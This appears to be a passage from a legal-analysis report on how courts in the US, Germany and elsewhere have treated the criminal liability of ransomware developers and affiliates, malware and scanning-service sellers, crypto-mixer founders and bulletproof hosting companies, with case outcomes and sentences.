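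Khoroshev's and Panev's cases had not reached verdicts as of the department's last announcements about them, but Maksim Silnikau was convicted. Silnikau, a Belarusian, created a ransomware service called Ransom Cartel in 2021. He recruited affiliates on forums and dealt with brokers who sold access to company networks, according to Constantinescu (2026), in *Ransom Cartel operator Maksim Silnikau jailed for 16 years*. He gave affiliates stolen logins and encryption tools, and ran a hidden site where they negotiated with victims and divided the money. Paganini (2026), in *Ransom Cartel Leader Sentenced to 16 Years in U.S*, compared him to a franchise owner. The comparison slightly understates his role, since supplying stolen logins is direct help with the break-in.

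The affiliates attacked at least 18 companies between 2021 and 2023. The victims included law firms and a small medical technology company, and some suffered months of disruption, according to CyberScoop's *Ransom Cartel creator sentenced to 16 years in prison*. The gang tried to extort at least $5.2 million and caused losses conservatively estimated at $6.7 million.

On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in Virginia sentenced Silnikau to 16 years. He had pleaded guilty to three counts, according to Yona, in *Creator of "Ransom Cartel" Gets 16 Years for Cybercrimes*: a conspiracy involving computer damage, extortion and intrusion; a wire fraud conspiracy; and aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years to any other term. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines raised his offence level by four because he had created and run the operation. The resulting range was 235 to 293 months,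 before statutory limits, and the judge gave him 192.

### Sentences for developers, affiliates and helpers

Silnikau received a longer sentence than Yaroslav Vasinskyi, an affiliate of the REvil gang who carried out more than 2,500 attacks and demanded over $700 million. Vasinskyi received 13 years and seven months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. But Daniel Hulea, an affiliate of another service, NetWalker, got 20 years, The Hacker News reported.

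Affiliates with fewer victims have received much shorter sentences. In 2023, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, who all worked in cybersecurity, used a ransomware service called ALPHV BlackCat and agreed to pay its administrators 20 per cent of each ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, so the administrators' share would have been about $240,000, leaving each of the three men about $320,000. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino, who negotiated on behalf of ransomware victims, received 70 months. He had also sold BlackCat attackers confidential information about his employer's clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S.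 Victims Sentenced*.

The access broker Aleksei Volkov was paid much like a ransomware developer, although he did not run the service he helped. He charged up to $1,000 for access to a network, plus a percentage of the profits, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Two victims paid about $1.5 million between them, of which he received more than $256,000, or about 17 per cent. He pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to commit computer fraud and trafficking in access information, and was sentenced to 81 months. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated for the Karakurt gang, was sentenced to 102 months for conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global ransomware group negotiator involved in $56 million cyberattacks sentenced*.

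In September 2026 a Zurich court sentenced a Ukrainian man to 12 years and nine months in prison after finding that he was the lead developer of three kinds of ransomware, including Nefilim (Cluley, 2026, *Ukrainian ransomware developer jailed for nearly 13 years*). A month later an American court sentenced Artem Stryzhak to 70 months for attacks using Nefilim and another program, Hive (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*).

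These sentences are hard to compare because the defendants faced different charges and caused very different amounts of harm. Still, neither Silnikau nor the man in Zurich received a light sentence, even though both stayed out of victims' networks, and Silnikau's central role counted against him.

### Why conspiracy fits so easily

Conspiracy cases against suppliers usually depend on whether there was an agreement. Ransomware services have explicit terms. An affiliate applies, the developers approve the application, and both sides know how they will divide the money. Bitcoin transactions are recorded permanently on a public ledger, so investigators can sometimes trace the agreed percentage to the developers after an attack.

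The share also gives the developer a stake in each crime, because the developer earns nothing from an attack unless the victim pays. The *Lauria* court would have inferred intent from an inflated price, and this stake is stronger evidence. Taking a percentage is suspicious here because all of the income comes from extortion. A shopping website that takes a commission on every sale also makes money from the occasional fraudulent seller, but nobody would infer from that alone that it had agreed to the fraud.

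Prosecutors in *Falcone* failed because they could not show that the sugar dealer knew the distillers were working together. LockBit's developers recruited the affiliates and organised the group. If defence lawyers argued that each affiliate had made a separate deal, the developers would still be a party to all of them. The developers also kept helping after the break-in by running the chat page and the leak site while the affiliate demanded money, which answers the objection that a toolmaker's part ends with the sale.

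Silnikau, Volkov and the three BlackCat affiliates all pleaded guilty, perhaps because of the evidence against them, so no jury had to draw these inferences.

### A programmer on a wage

Panev is a harder case because his pay did not depend on any particular ransom. LockBit's administrator sent him about $10,000 a month between June 2022 and February 2024, more than $230,000 in all. After his arrest in Israel in August 2024, he admitted to authorities there that he had written code for LockBit for regular pay. The code disabled antivirus software, spread malware across a victim's network and printed the ransom note on all its printers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Dual Russian And Israeli National As Developer Of Lockbit Ransomware*.

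A fixed wage removes one kind of evidence that Panev intended the extortion, but it doesn't remove the agreement to commit it. A getaway driver who takes a flat $5,000 has joined the robbery just as much as one who takes a fifth of the money. Panev's alleged tasks also make it hard for him to deny knowing what the software was for, since a program that prints ransom notes has only one plausible use. Walker reported that Panev's computer held a password for the control panel and administrator access to a store of LockBit's source code, which contained a copy of the ransom note. Panev had also discussed work on the panel and the builder with LockBit's administrator.

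His lawyers may also be able to use the dates in his defense. According to Walker's summary, Panev was working for LockBit by January 2022 at the latest, but two of the thirteen attacks in the charges took place in late 2021. The Justice Department says he had been a developer since 2019. To convict him over those two attacks, prosecutors would have to prove that he was involved early enough, because a person cannot help with a crime that is already over.

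Israel extradited him in March 2025. He was in custody awaiting trial in New Jersey when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*. The department does not appear to have announced a plea, verdict or sentence since.

A programmer with a narrower job would be harder to convict. Someone LockBit hired only to build the chat page might have thought he was working for an ordinary company, and prosecutors would need messages or other evidence that he knew otherwise. The conviction of Oleksii Lytvynenko, who wrote code for the Conti ransomware group, does not help much with this question because he also broke into networks. He received four years for wire fraud conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026).

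### A kit sold once for a flat fee

Suppose a programmer sells a ransomware kit on a forum for $500 and never hears from the buyer again. He gets no share of any ransom and doesn't know who the victims will be. The only obvious agreement is the sale, so a conspiracy charge would be much weaker than the one against Khoroshev.

A charge of aiding and abetting might work better. In *Rosemond* the Supreme Court left open whether a gun-shop owner who knows what a customer plans, but does not care, is an accomplice. The programmer is in a worse position because guns, unlike ransomware, have lawful uses. If he advertised the kit as ransomware, a jury could reasonably infer that he intended the extortion. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he helped with an actual crime, whereas in England he could be guilty under the Serious Crime Act even if the buyer never attacked anyone. If the buyer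 resold the kit, the programmer could also argue, as Peoni did about his counterfeit notes, that his sale was too far removed from the crime.

None of the developers discussed here sold a program and then ended their involvement. Silnikau's earlier product, Reveton, comes closest. Prosecutors say that he and two others created it in 2011 and that it let unskilled criminals launch ransomware attacks for a fee, but the group also used it to extort about $400,000 a month, according to The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*. One reason developers stay involved may be that antivirus companies learn to recognise ransomware once it is in circulation, so buyers want updates. A developer who provides them deals with his customers again, probably after learning what they did with the last version.

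## Makers of software with lawful uses

Unlike ransomware, some tools that criminals use also have lawful uses. Support technicians control other people's computers remotely every day, and a programmer might test his files against antivirus products to find out why customers' computers keep blocking them. American prosecutors have still won convictions against people who sold both kinds of tool, and much of the evidence concerned how the sellers found and treated their customers.

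### Two remote-access programs

Taylor Huddleston developed and sold NanoCore, which let users steal passwords, emails and instant messages from other people's computers and turn on their webcams without their noticing, according to the Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018). A technician fixing a colleague's laptop may need to open her files, but he has no reason to film her secretly. Buyers infected or tried to infect more than 100,000 computers with NanoCore.

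Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, was licensing software, which companies legitimately use to make sure that only paying customers can run their programs. But Huddleston used it to help Zachary Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. Net Seal is closer than NanoCore to the sugar in *Falcone*, because the business Huddleston knew he was helping made it incriminating.

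He pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he had intended customers to use his products maliciously. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because of his admission, prosecutors did not have to prove intent, which is usually the hardest part of a case against a supplier, and it is unknown whether their evidence would have convinced a jury.

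Colton Grubbs released the program LuminosityLink in April 2015 and sold it for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. He marketed it to Windows administrators who needed to "manage a large number of computers concurrently," according to The Hacker News (2018). It could also record what victims typed and watch them through their cameras.

Grubbs admitted knowing that some customers would use the program to control other people's computers without their consent, according to the Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*. Louis Lauria had also admitted knowing what some of his customers did, and the California court did not think that was enough to put him on trial. But Grubbs also advised customers on how to use LuminosityLink for break-ins, in posts and group chats on sites such as HackForums.net, according to Fox News' *Kentucky man sold program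 that spied on victims, must forfeit $725G*. A seller who explains how to break into someone else's computer is helping with the intrusion, even if he advertises the program for Windows administrators.

In July 2017 Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment. He tried to hide his laptop, his hard drives and a debit card, and moved 114 bitcoin, then worth about $273,000, into six other wallets, CyberScoop reported. Hiding evidence suggests that a person knows he has done something wrong, but it is weak evidence of what he wanted his customers to do. Grubbs was convicted of removing property to prevent its seizure, as well as of conspiring to access computers unlawfully and to launder money. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison and forfeited the bitcoin, which by then was worth more than $725,000.

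### A virus scanner for people who write viruses

Ruslans Bondars denied any criminal purpose and went to trial. From at least 2009 until 2016, he and a childhood friend, Jurijs Martisevs, ran Scan4you, which told customers whether antivirus programs would detect a file or web address. Judge Diaz (2020) explained in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* that Scan4you, unlike other scanning services, did not pass its results to antivirus companies. A hacker could therefore test a new virus without alerting those companies, and keep changing it until none of their products detected it. One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States and cost a single retailer about $292 million, according to LSM's *Latvian national sentenced to 14 years in US prison over hacking*.

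Bondars maintained that Scan4you was a legitimate service and that people had good reason to want anonymity. To support this, his lawyers said that Trend Micro, an antivirus company, had improperly accessed Scan4you's administrative page and given the FBI what it found there. If an antivirus company would do that, an honest customer might well prefer to keep his files away from it. The judge let the defence question the FBI agent at length about Trend Micro, but did not let them suggest that the agent had broken the law by accepting the information.

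The prosecution showed that Bondars and Martisevs had advertised Scan4you on hacking forums and other malware products on the Scan4you website. They used false names and had agreements with prolific hackers. Martisevs testified that the two had used the service to develop their own malware. In 2013 he told Bondars that American authorities were investigating them, and Bondars replied that they should be discreet. Martisevs later sent him an article describing Scan4you as perhaps the best-known service of its kind, with the comment "This is all about us." They discussed scaling back but continued as before.

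The jury convicted Bondars of conspiring to commit computer intrusions, conspiring to commit wire fraud, and aiding and abetting computer intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. He received 168 months in prison, more than five times Huddleston's sentence.

On appeal, Bondars made the arguments that any supplier with thousands of anonymous customers would make. He said the trial judge should have told the jury that merely selling something to a criminal is not a conspiracy. The appeals court thought the instructions had conveyed this well enough, and that the jury was unlikely to have convicted him for mere sales when the evidence of an agreement with Martisevs was so strong. Bondars also said that he had never communicated with customers and knew of no individual's plans. The court replied that a conspirator need not know who all the other members are. Prosecutors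 did have to show that he knew of a crime and intended to further that particular crime, but they could do so with circumstantial evidence.

The court based this on *Zambrano*, a 1985 case about a man who sold blank plastic cards. Middlemen turned them into counterfeit credit cards and resold them, and the supplier argued that he was too far removed from the fraud. The *Zambrano* court upheld his conviction because those buyers would have had no reason to buy the cards except to commit fraud. Blank cards have many lawful uses, so the inference depended on the circumstances of this particular trade. That reasoning fits Scan4you less well, since a few of its customers may have been honest programmers, and the appeals court did not say otherwise.

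The court also relied on *Rosemond*, under which knowledge is nearly enough to prove the intent of someone who takes an active part in a crime. Bondars looked more like a participant than a seller because he ran the technical side of the service and took half the proceeds. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, even in the same circuit.

### Backpage, FedEx and the three factors

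Two prosecutions that did not involve hacking show how much a company's treatment of its customers matters. Just Security's guide for lawyers compares them to predict how prosecutors would approach a company that makes generative AI.

Backpage.com was a classified advertising site that American prosecutors called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. They seized it in 2018 and charged seven people who helped run it. The main statute, the Travel Act, required proof that the defendants intended to promote or facilitate an unlawful business. According to the indictment, employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and then published them, coached advertisers on wording that would pass the site's own moderation, and capped the number of reports that Backpage sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. When its competitor Craigslist closed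 its adult section, Backpage tried to win that business. Backpage's chief executive and its sales and marketing director pleaded guilty and testified, and a jury convicted three other executives.

In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. The company had carried parcels for online pharmacies that sold drugs to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had all told FedEx that this was illegal, and that it kept shipping even after learning that pharmacy owners had been arrested and convicted. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury. Four days in, prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. The judge had just asked them to produce two drug enforcement agents who had dealt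 regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

One of the three factors the guide draws from the contrast is how specific the help was. Backpage's staff rewrote individual advertisements, whereas FedEx collected and delivered boxes. Grubbs also gave specific advice on break-ins, which is probably the most damaging fact in his case. But Bondars never dealt with customers directly and still received the longest sentence of the three software sellers, so avoiding contact with customers does not by itself protect a supplier.

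Another factor in the guide is whether the help mainly benefited criminals. FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customer, while Backpage's coaching was useful only to people selling something illegal. Equal treatment is good evidence of innocence when most customers are honest, as FedEx's were. It would have been weak evidence of innocence for Scan4you, which could have offered every customer the same terms while serving mostly hackers.

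The remaining factor is business strategy, or whether the company chose its features and market to attract criminals. Backpage did, according to prosecutors, whereas online pharmacies were a small fraction of FedEx's business. This factor resembles the question in *Cox* of whether a company tailored its service to infringement. But *Cox* excuses any service with substantial lawful uses, while the guide's factor could count against a company with a product like that if its managers courted criminals.

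The FedEx half of the comparison is weaker than it looks. No court ruled on whether the company's conduct was criminal, and the prosecution may have collapsed because of what the two agents would have said. UPS had paid a large sum over similar conduct without going to trial. A smaller carrier that received the same warnings would be rash to assume that prosecutors would drop the case against it too.

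The three factors also give courts no guidance on privacy. Scan4you's main selling point was anonymity, which honest VPN companies also sell. The maker of a privacy tool knows it will appeal to criminals but may be unable to tell which users they are.

### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

The Ethereum network keeps a public record of cryptocurrency payments, so anyone can trace them. Tornado Cash, which Roman Storm and his two co-founders developed in 2019, makes tracing harder by letting users deposit cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw it to a different address. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the network, do the mixing. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), these contracts could not be changed and the founders never held the users' money. Storm therefore had no accounts to close, unlike a hosting company with a criminal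 customer.

Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. Both sides seemed to accept that he had not laundered money himself, that he had learned that criminals used the service, and that some users were law-abiding. They disagreed about whether he willingly took part in the laundering.

The prosecution's case rested on more than writing code. Storm and his partners had paid for infrastructure Tornado Cash needed, promoted the service, and cashed out more than $12 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. The FBI publicly attributed the Ronin hack, in which hackers stole hundreds of millions of dollars, to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. Storm kept providing the service while the group moved the money through it.

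Storm's lawyers compared Tornado Cash to a VPN, an encrypted messaging app and a hammer. They said most of the money passing through it had no connection with crime, and that the developers had tried to block users in certain places. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* reports that Storm had also added a screening tool from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, to the Tornado Cash website. Prosecutors replied that he had chosen not to adopt strong safeguards because he put profit first.

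On 6 August 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, which together carry up to 40 years.

The name of the offence is misleading, because section 1960 covers anyone who transmits money he knows comes from crime, as well as businesses without the right licence. The department presented Storm's conviction as one for knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds. Just Security's guide warns that such statutes need separate analysis, because a defendant who knows the money comes from crime may be guilty even if he did nothing to encourage that crime. That could explain why jurors agreed on this charge and not on the others, but it is only a guess, and the charge still required them to find that Storm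 had joined a conspiracy.

Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to acquit him. She heard argument the following April but had not ruled by late August 2026, when she set a retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His lawyers have cited *Cox* to her. It is a copyright decision, but its reasoning about companies whose customers misuse a general service helps his case. Storm also complains of a double standard. Court documents showed that in 2022 Chainalysis, which helped the government build the case, itself earned fees as a relayer, a service that helps users withdraw money from Tornado Cash privately.

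Defendants in other mixer cases have been convicted. A Dutch court convicted Storm's fellow co-founder Alexey Pertsev in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In September 2026 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. That ruling gives little guidance on Storm's position because, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the appeal concerned where prosecutors could bring the case and whether the evidence reliably linked Sterlingov to the service.

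### The Justice Department on "neutral tools"

Fifteen days after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, tried to reassure software developers. He told a cryptocurrency industry meeting in Wyoming that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent," should not generally be held responsible for other people's misuse of them (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He added that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime," according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025).

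He also promised that the department would not approve new charges under the part of section 1960 that covers criminal proceeds if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of their money. But he said that other charges might be appropriate if there was criminal intent, and that prosecutors would consider everything a developer did "end-to-end." Under that approach, prosecutors have more conduct to consider when a developer also runs a website and promotes the product than when a developer only publishes the program.

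Apart from the promise about section 1960, Galeotti's speech mostly restated existing law. Aiding and abetting and conspiracy already required intent, and Huddleston admitted that he had it, so the speech would not have helped him. Galeotti also gave no test for neutrality. The same remote-access program may be neutral or incriminating depending on whether its seller advertises to companies or to hackers.

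Frank Corva argued in Bitcoin Magazine that prosecutors would still have charged Storm after the speech. He thought much of the evidence of intent in such cases was the developers' reactions to criminals using their software, including apparent jokes. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, pointed out that the policy was discretionary and did not bind prosecutors as law, The Rage reported. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, restated the policy in April 2026 (Keely, 2026, *DOJ's Blanche Says Scrutiny Is On Crypto Crimes, Not Coders*). His department still intends to retry Storm. This doesn't strictly break Galeotti's promise, which covered only new charges under section 1960.

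Congress could give developers firmer protection. A bipartisan bill from February 2026 would shield them from prosecution, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

### Code as speech

Van Valkenburgh thinks Galeotti was wrong to focus on developers' intent. In his view, the First Amendment to the American constitution, which protects freedom of speech, covers the mere publication of software whatever the author's intentions. Programmers read each other's code, learn from it and argue about it, as chemists do with papers. A chemist may publish a textbook knowing that some reader will use it to make a bomb, and the government cannot prosecute her by showing that she disliked the victims. If code has the same protection, prosecutors should not search a developer's private messages for signs of ill intent. The developer of an immutable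 program has even less control over it than an author has over a book, because the author can refuse to print another edition.

Every developer of a privacy tool knows that criminals will want it, so a rule that made knowledge enough for liability could reach nearly all of them. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, told the judge in Roman Storm's case that his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code other people misused. At the hearing in April 2026, one prosecutor seemed to suggest that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal money in Tornado Cash might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

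All of these defendants did more than publish. Grubbs coached people who wanted to break into computers, Bondars ran a service, and Storm paid for infrastructure and took a profit. Using words to commit a crime does not make the crime protected speech, and a burglar's accomplice can be punished for explaining how the alarm works. Code can also do more for a criminal than a textbook can. The reader of a chemistry book still has to obtain the materials and make the bomb, but someone who bought NanoCore could spy on a stranger without understanding a line of its code.

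That answer is much weaker against a programmer who posts a tool online, earns nothing from it and never speaks to a user. If he did not mean to assist a crime, Galeotti's policy and Van Valkenburgh's argument both protect him. If he privately hoped that thieves would use it, Galeotti's words would leave him open to prosecution, while Van Valkenburgh's argument would leave him as free to publish as the chemist.

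## Hosting companies that ignore abuse complaints

Unlike a programmer who publishes a tool and may lose all contact with its users, a hosting company keeps supplying its customers month after month, and sooner or later it receives a complaint about what one of them is doing. Every large host has some criminal customers. Ordinary hosts remove them when they find out, while bulletproof hosts sell a promise to keep them online despite complaints.

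### What happens to a complaint

Suppose a bank finds a copy of its login page on a stranger's server. Public registers list the company responsible for each block of IP addresses, the numbers that identify servers on the internet, so the bank looks up the company and writes to it. An ordinary host forwards the complaint to its customer, whose website may have been hacked, and suspends the server if the page stays up. If the host does nothing, the bank can complain to the upstream provider, the larger company that connects the host to the internet. It can also report the address to blocklist operators, whose lists many networks use to refuse traffic.

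A bulletproof host may register its IP addresses to a shell company so that complaints and police requests go astray, and it gives a customer a new address when the old one is blocklisted. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a blog post by the internet-scanning company Censys, many operators now lease servers through chains of resellers and change addresses often. Their customers are then mixed in with the lawful customers of respectable providers, and outsiders can rarely tell what the operator intends.

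A low response rate is not conclusive either. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines a Dutch host reputed to be bulletproof, using records that investigators copied in a 2020 raid. In nine years the company received 1.3 million abuse reports, and the researchers could link only 2.6 per cent of them to a message from the company to the customer concerned. But about three-quarters of the reports concerned copyright, and many of these came from anti-piracy firms that file them in bulk. Excluding copyright reports, the rate was almost 10 per cent, and for reports of child sexual abuse material it was 46 per cent. The company gave more attention to blocklists, police inquiries and networks that might disconnect it than to individual complainants. This is a poor record, especially as telling a customer about a complaint is much less than removing him, but a negligent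 company that did only what it needed to stay in business could have the same record. The company was still operating in 2025, and the authorities have not announced the outcome of their investigation.

### MaxiDed's price list

The evidence of intent is much clearer for MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of data from its database.

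MaxiDed had no IP addresses of its own. Fourteen outside merchants advertised servers on its website, and when a customer paid, the merchant rented the machine from a legitimate company and MaxiDed kept 20 per cent. The servers came from 394 such companies. A company that received a complaint could shut down one server, but the customer, who had paid in advance, bore the loss and could rent another. Customers limited their losses by taking short leases on the riskiest servers, with a median of 31 days, compared with 91 days for servers on which MaxiDed allowed no abuse.

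For each server, the merchant ticked boxes to show which of twelve activities he would allow. These included pirated software, counterfeit pharmacies, spamming programs and "spoofing", which means forging the source of internet traffic, usually to flood a victim's website. One box was labelled "DMCA ignore", a promise to disregard complaints under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

About 66 per cent of MaxiDed's 6,782 paying customers had bought at least one server that allowed abuse. These servers accounted for 9,439 orders, compared with 4,832 for all other servers. The company took in about $3.4 million over the seven years, but the researchers did not work out how much of that came from abuse.

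The 66 per cent figure is an uncertain measure of how many customers were criminals. The twelve activities included adult content, gambling and a type of VPN, which can all be lawful. For about 45 per cent of the rented abuse-tolerant servers, the merchant allowed nothing riskier than adult content, VPNs, streaming, file sharing and pirated software. Only about one in seven came with permission for spoofing or for scanning the internet, which attackers do to find vulnerable machines. But some customers misused ordinary servers, and MaxiDed tolerated worse things than it advertised. Before the takedown, a researcher posed as a customer and asked for a server for malware, spam and controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An employee replied, "We don't mention what you want on the public list," and sent some links.

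The prices are better evidence of intent than the share of customers. In *Lauria*, the California court said that an inflated charge could show a supplier's stake in a crime. MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant servers cost a median of 40 to 54 per cent more than technically similar ones. The premium was smaller than researchers had expected of a bulletproof host, but customers were paying it so that MaxiDed would tolerate abuse. An ordinary host loses money on complaints because it has to pay people to read them, but when a provider suspended one customer's server over complaints, MaxiDed's staff offered to restore it for an "abuse fee" of $300.

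MaxiDed earned at most $280,000 in seven years, before wages and rent, so a small profit does not show that a hosting company is innocent. Its operators also made about $4.4 million from a file-sharing site that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. They ran the site on servers rented through MaxiDed and left about $400,000 of the bills unpaid.

### The bunker

Staff at the hosting company MaxiDed asked customers what they wanted to do. CyberBunker's operators deliberately did not ask, and the case against them nearly failed as a result.

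According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2023), the group behind CyberBunker began around 2000 in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. After a fire there led to the discovery of an ecstasy laboratory, the group's leader decided to move. In 2013 a foundation he chaired bought another old NATO bunker, in western Germany. CyberBunker's website offered to host anything except child pornography and terrorism, under a "stay online policy, no matter what!" Customers ordered by email without giving a name and paid more than 90 per cent of the rent in bitcoin. Some of them distributed child pornography despite the website's exclusion.

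To look respectable, the group behind CyberBunker set up email addresses for complaints, but it left about 80 per cent of the messages unread. It usually ignored the rest too, on the leader's detailed instructions. When a member did reply, he used a false name and a shell company's address, and wrote that the abuse would stop. He then told the customer that CyberBunker would try to keep the server online whatever was on it, and offered him a new address or a paid "Stealth-Service" to hide it. After a police request revealed that one customer was running a drug market, the leader destroyed the hard disk of that customer's server.

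Police raided the bunker in September 2019. Prosecutors charged eight people with offences connected to the organisation and with aiding more than 240,000 individual crimes, nearly all of them drug sales on a single online marketplace. The marketplace's operators paid CyberBunker up to €3,735 a month and were earning at least €100,000 a month in commission by 2019.

In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of membership in a criminal organisation. It did not convict them of founding it, because the leader had done that in the Netherlands before the period the charges covered. The leader received five years and nine months in prison, and the lightest sentence was one year, suspended. The court acquitted all eight of aiding the individual crimes. Both sides appealed, and in September 2023 the BGH upheld the convictions and the acquittals.

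### Knowing about some crime or other

German law requires an accomplice to have a "double intent", covering both his own help and the crime he is helping. In one respect this is easier to prove than the American standard, because the accomplice need not want the crime to happen. It is enough that he thinks it possible and accepts it. But he must have a particular crime in mind, at least in outline, including what sort of wrong it is and what it is directed against. *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (Safferling, 2023), a law professor's note on the case, explains that being willing to help with any offence is not enough.

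On this approach, a van owner who thinks her customer will probably burgle a warehouse, and accepts it, could be an accomplice without knowing which warehouse. She is not an accomplice if she rents to anyone and assumes that some of her customers will commit crimes. The BGH treated CyberBunker's operators like the van owner who rents to anyone, because when the crimes charged took place, they did not know who the tenants were or what was on the servers. In one case the leader learned on 26 August 2014 that a tenant was running a cannabis market. He kept hosting it, but the last sale charged had taken place two days earlier, and the court refused to apply his later knowledge to help he had already given.

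The BGH held that the group was a criminal organisation because it had promised to keep hosting customers after learning of their crimes. Renting out servers anonymously would not have been enough for that offence either. Anyone who keeps hosting a customer in those circumstances knows which crime he is helping and is an accomplice to it. The group had made this an essential part of its business, so its purpose was to commit crimes, even though the prosecution had not proved any of the individual charges of aiding. Each member needed only to know of that purpose, or to think it possible and accept it. The leader's partner, who kept the accounts, was sentenced to three years even though, as far as the court could establish, the partner never learned of any specific crime.

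A hosting company that shuts down each drug market as soon as it hears of it would therefore be in a much stronger position than CyberBunker, even if it never looks for one. The BGH, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, also said that the proportion of criminal customers was only an indication of what the business was for. It rejected the Trier judges' calculation that 83.86 per cent of customers used their servers for crime. The judges had counted seized servers with criminal content, but some customers rented several servers and some servers held several customers' sites. The count also covered only the day of the raid, not six years of business. The convictions stood because the evidence as a whole showed that most of the rented space was used for crime throughout those years.

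The German rule on aiding is flawed because it rewards a host for not reading its mail. In the United States, prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, though they would still need other evidence of intent. Section 46 of England's Serious Crime Act would probably fit the CyberBunker case better, because it does not require a belief about which offence the help will serve. The BGH saw no reason to relax the German requirement for cybercrime and left any change to the legislature.

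Germany's legislature had already made it an offence to operate a criminal trading platform on the internet, under section 127 of the criminal code, in force since October 2021. The drafters were concerned about people who run a marketplace designed for illegal goods but do not know what any particular seller is offering. The offence came too late for CyberBunker and might not have helped much, because the operators rented servers to people who ran marketplaces and ran none themselves. A prosecutor could charge a host with aiding the new offence, and would have to prove only that the host knew a tenant's site was a criminal marketplace, not that it knew what was on sale there. But CyberBunker's operators did not know even that until after the sales in the charges.

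### Two American convictions

American prosecutors have also charged hosts over their part in a common scheme. Aleksandr Grichishkin, a Russian, and three partners ran a bulletproof host from 2008 to 2015. Criminals used it to spread malware and attack banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Individuals Plead Guilty to RICO Conspiracy Involving “Bulletproof Hosting” for Cybercriminals*. All four admitted conspiring to violate the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 statute aimed at organised crime. It prohibits running an enterprise through a pattern of certain crimes, such as wire fraud, or conspiring to do so. The Supreme Court held in *Salinas v. United States* (1997) that a conspirator need not agree to commit any of those crimes himself, as long as he adopts the aim of furthering the scheme. Like the German organisation offence, RICO conspiracy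 therefore punishes people for joining the common effort, but prosecutors must prove that they meant to further it.

Grichishkin's work for his customers was good evidence of that. SC Media reported that he monitored the sites that blocklisted malicious servers, bought new infrastructure and moved the flagged content there. A host that does this is using complaints to help criminals avoid being blocked. He faced up to 20 years in prison, and in December 2021 a federal judge in Michigan sentenced him to 60 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Man Sentenced for Providing ‘Bulletproof Hosting’ for Cybercriminals*.

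Mihai Paunescu, a Romanian known online as "Virus", rented servers and IP addresses from legitimate providers and passed them on to criminals, according to The Record's *Gozi malware hacker sentenced to three years in US prison*. The criminals used his service to distribute Gozi, Zeus and other programs that steal financial information. Police arrested him in Colombia in 2021, and he pleaded guilty in New York in February 2023, SecurityWeek's *Romanian Operator of Bulletproof Hosting Service Sentenced to Prison in US* reported. The court sentenced him to three years in prison for conspiracy to commit computer intrusion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Romanian National Who Operated “Bulletproof Hosting” Service*.

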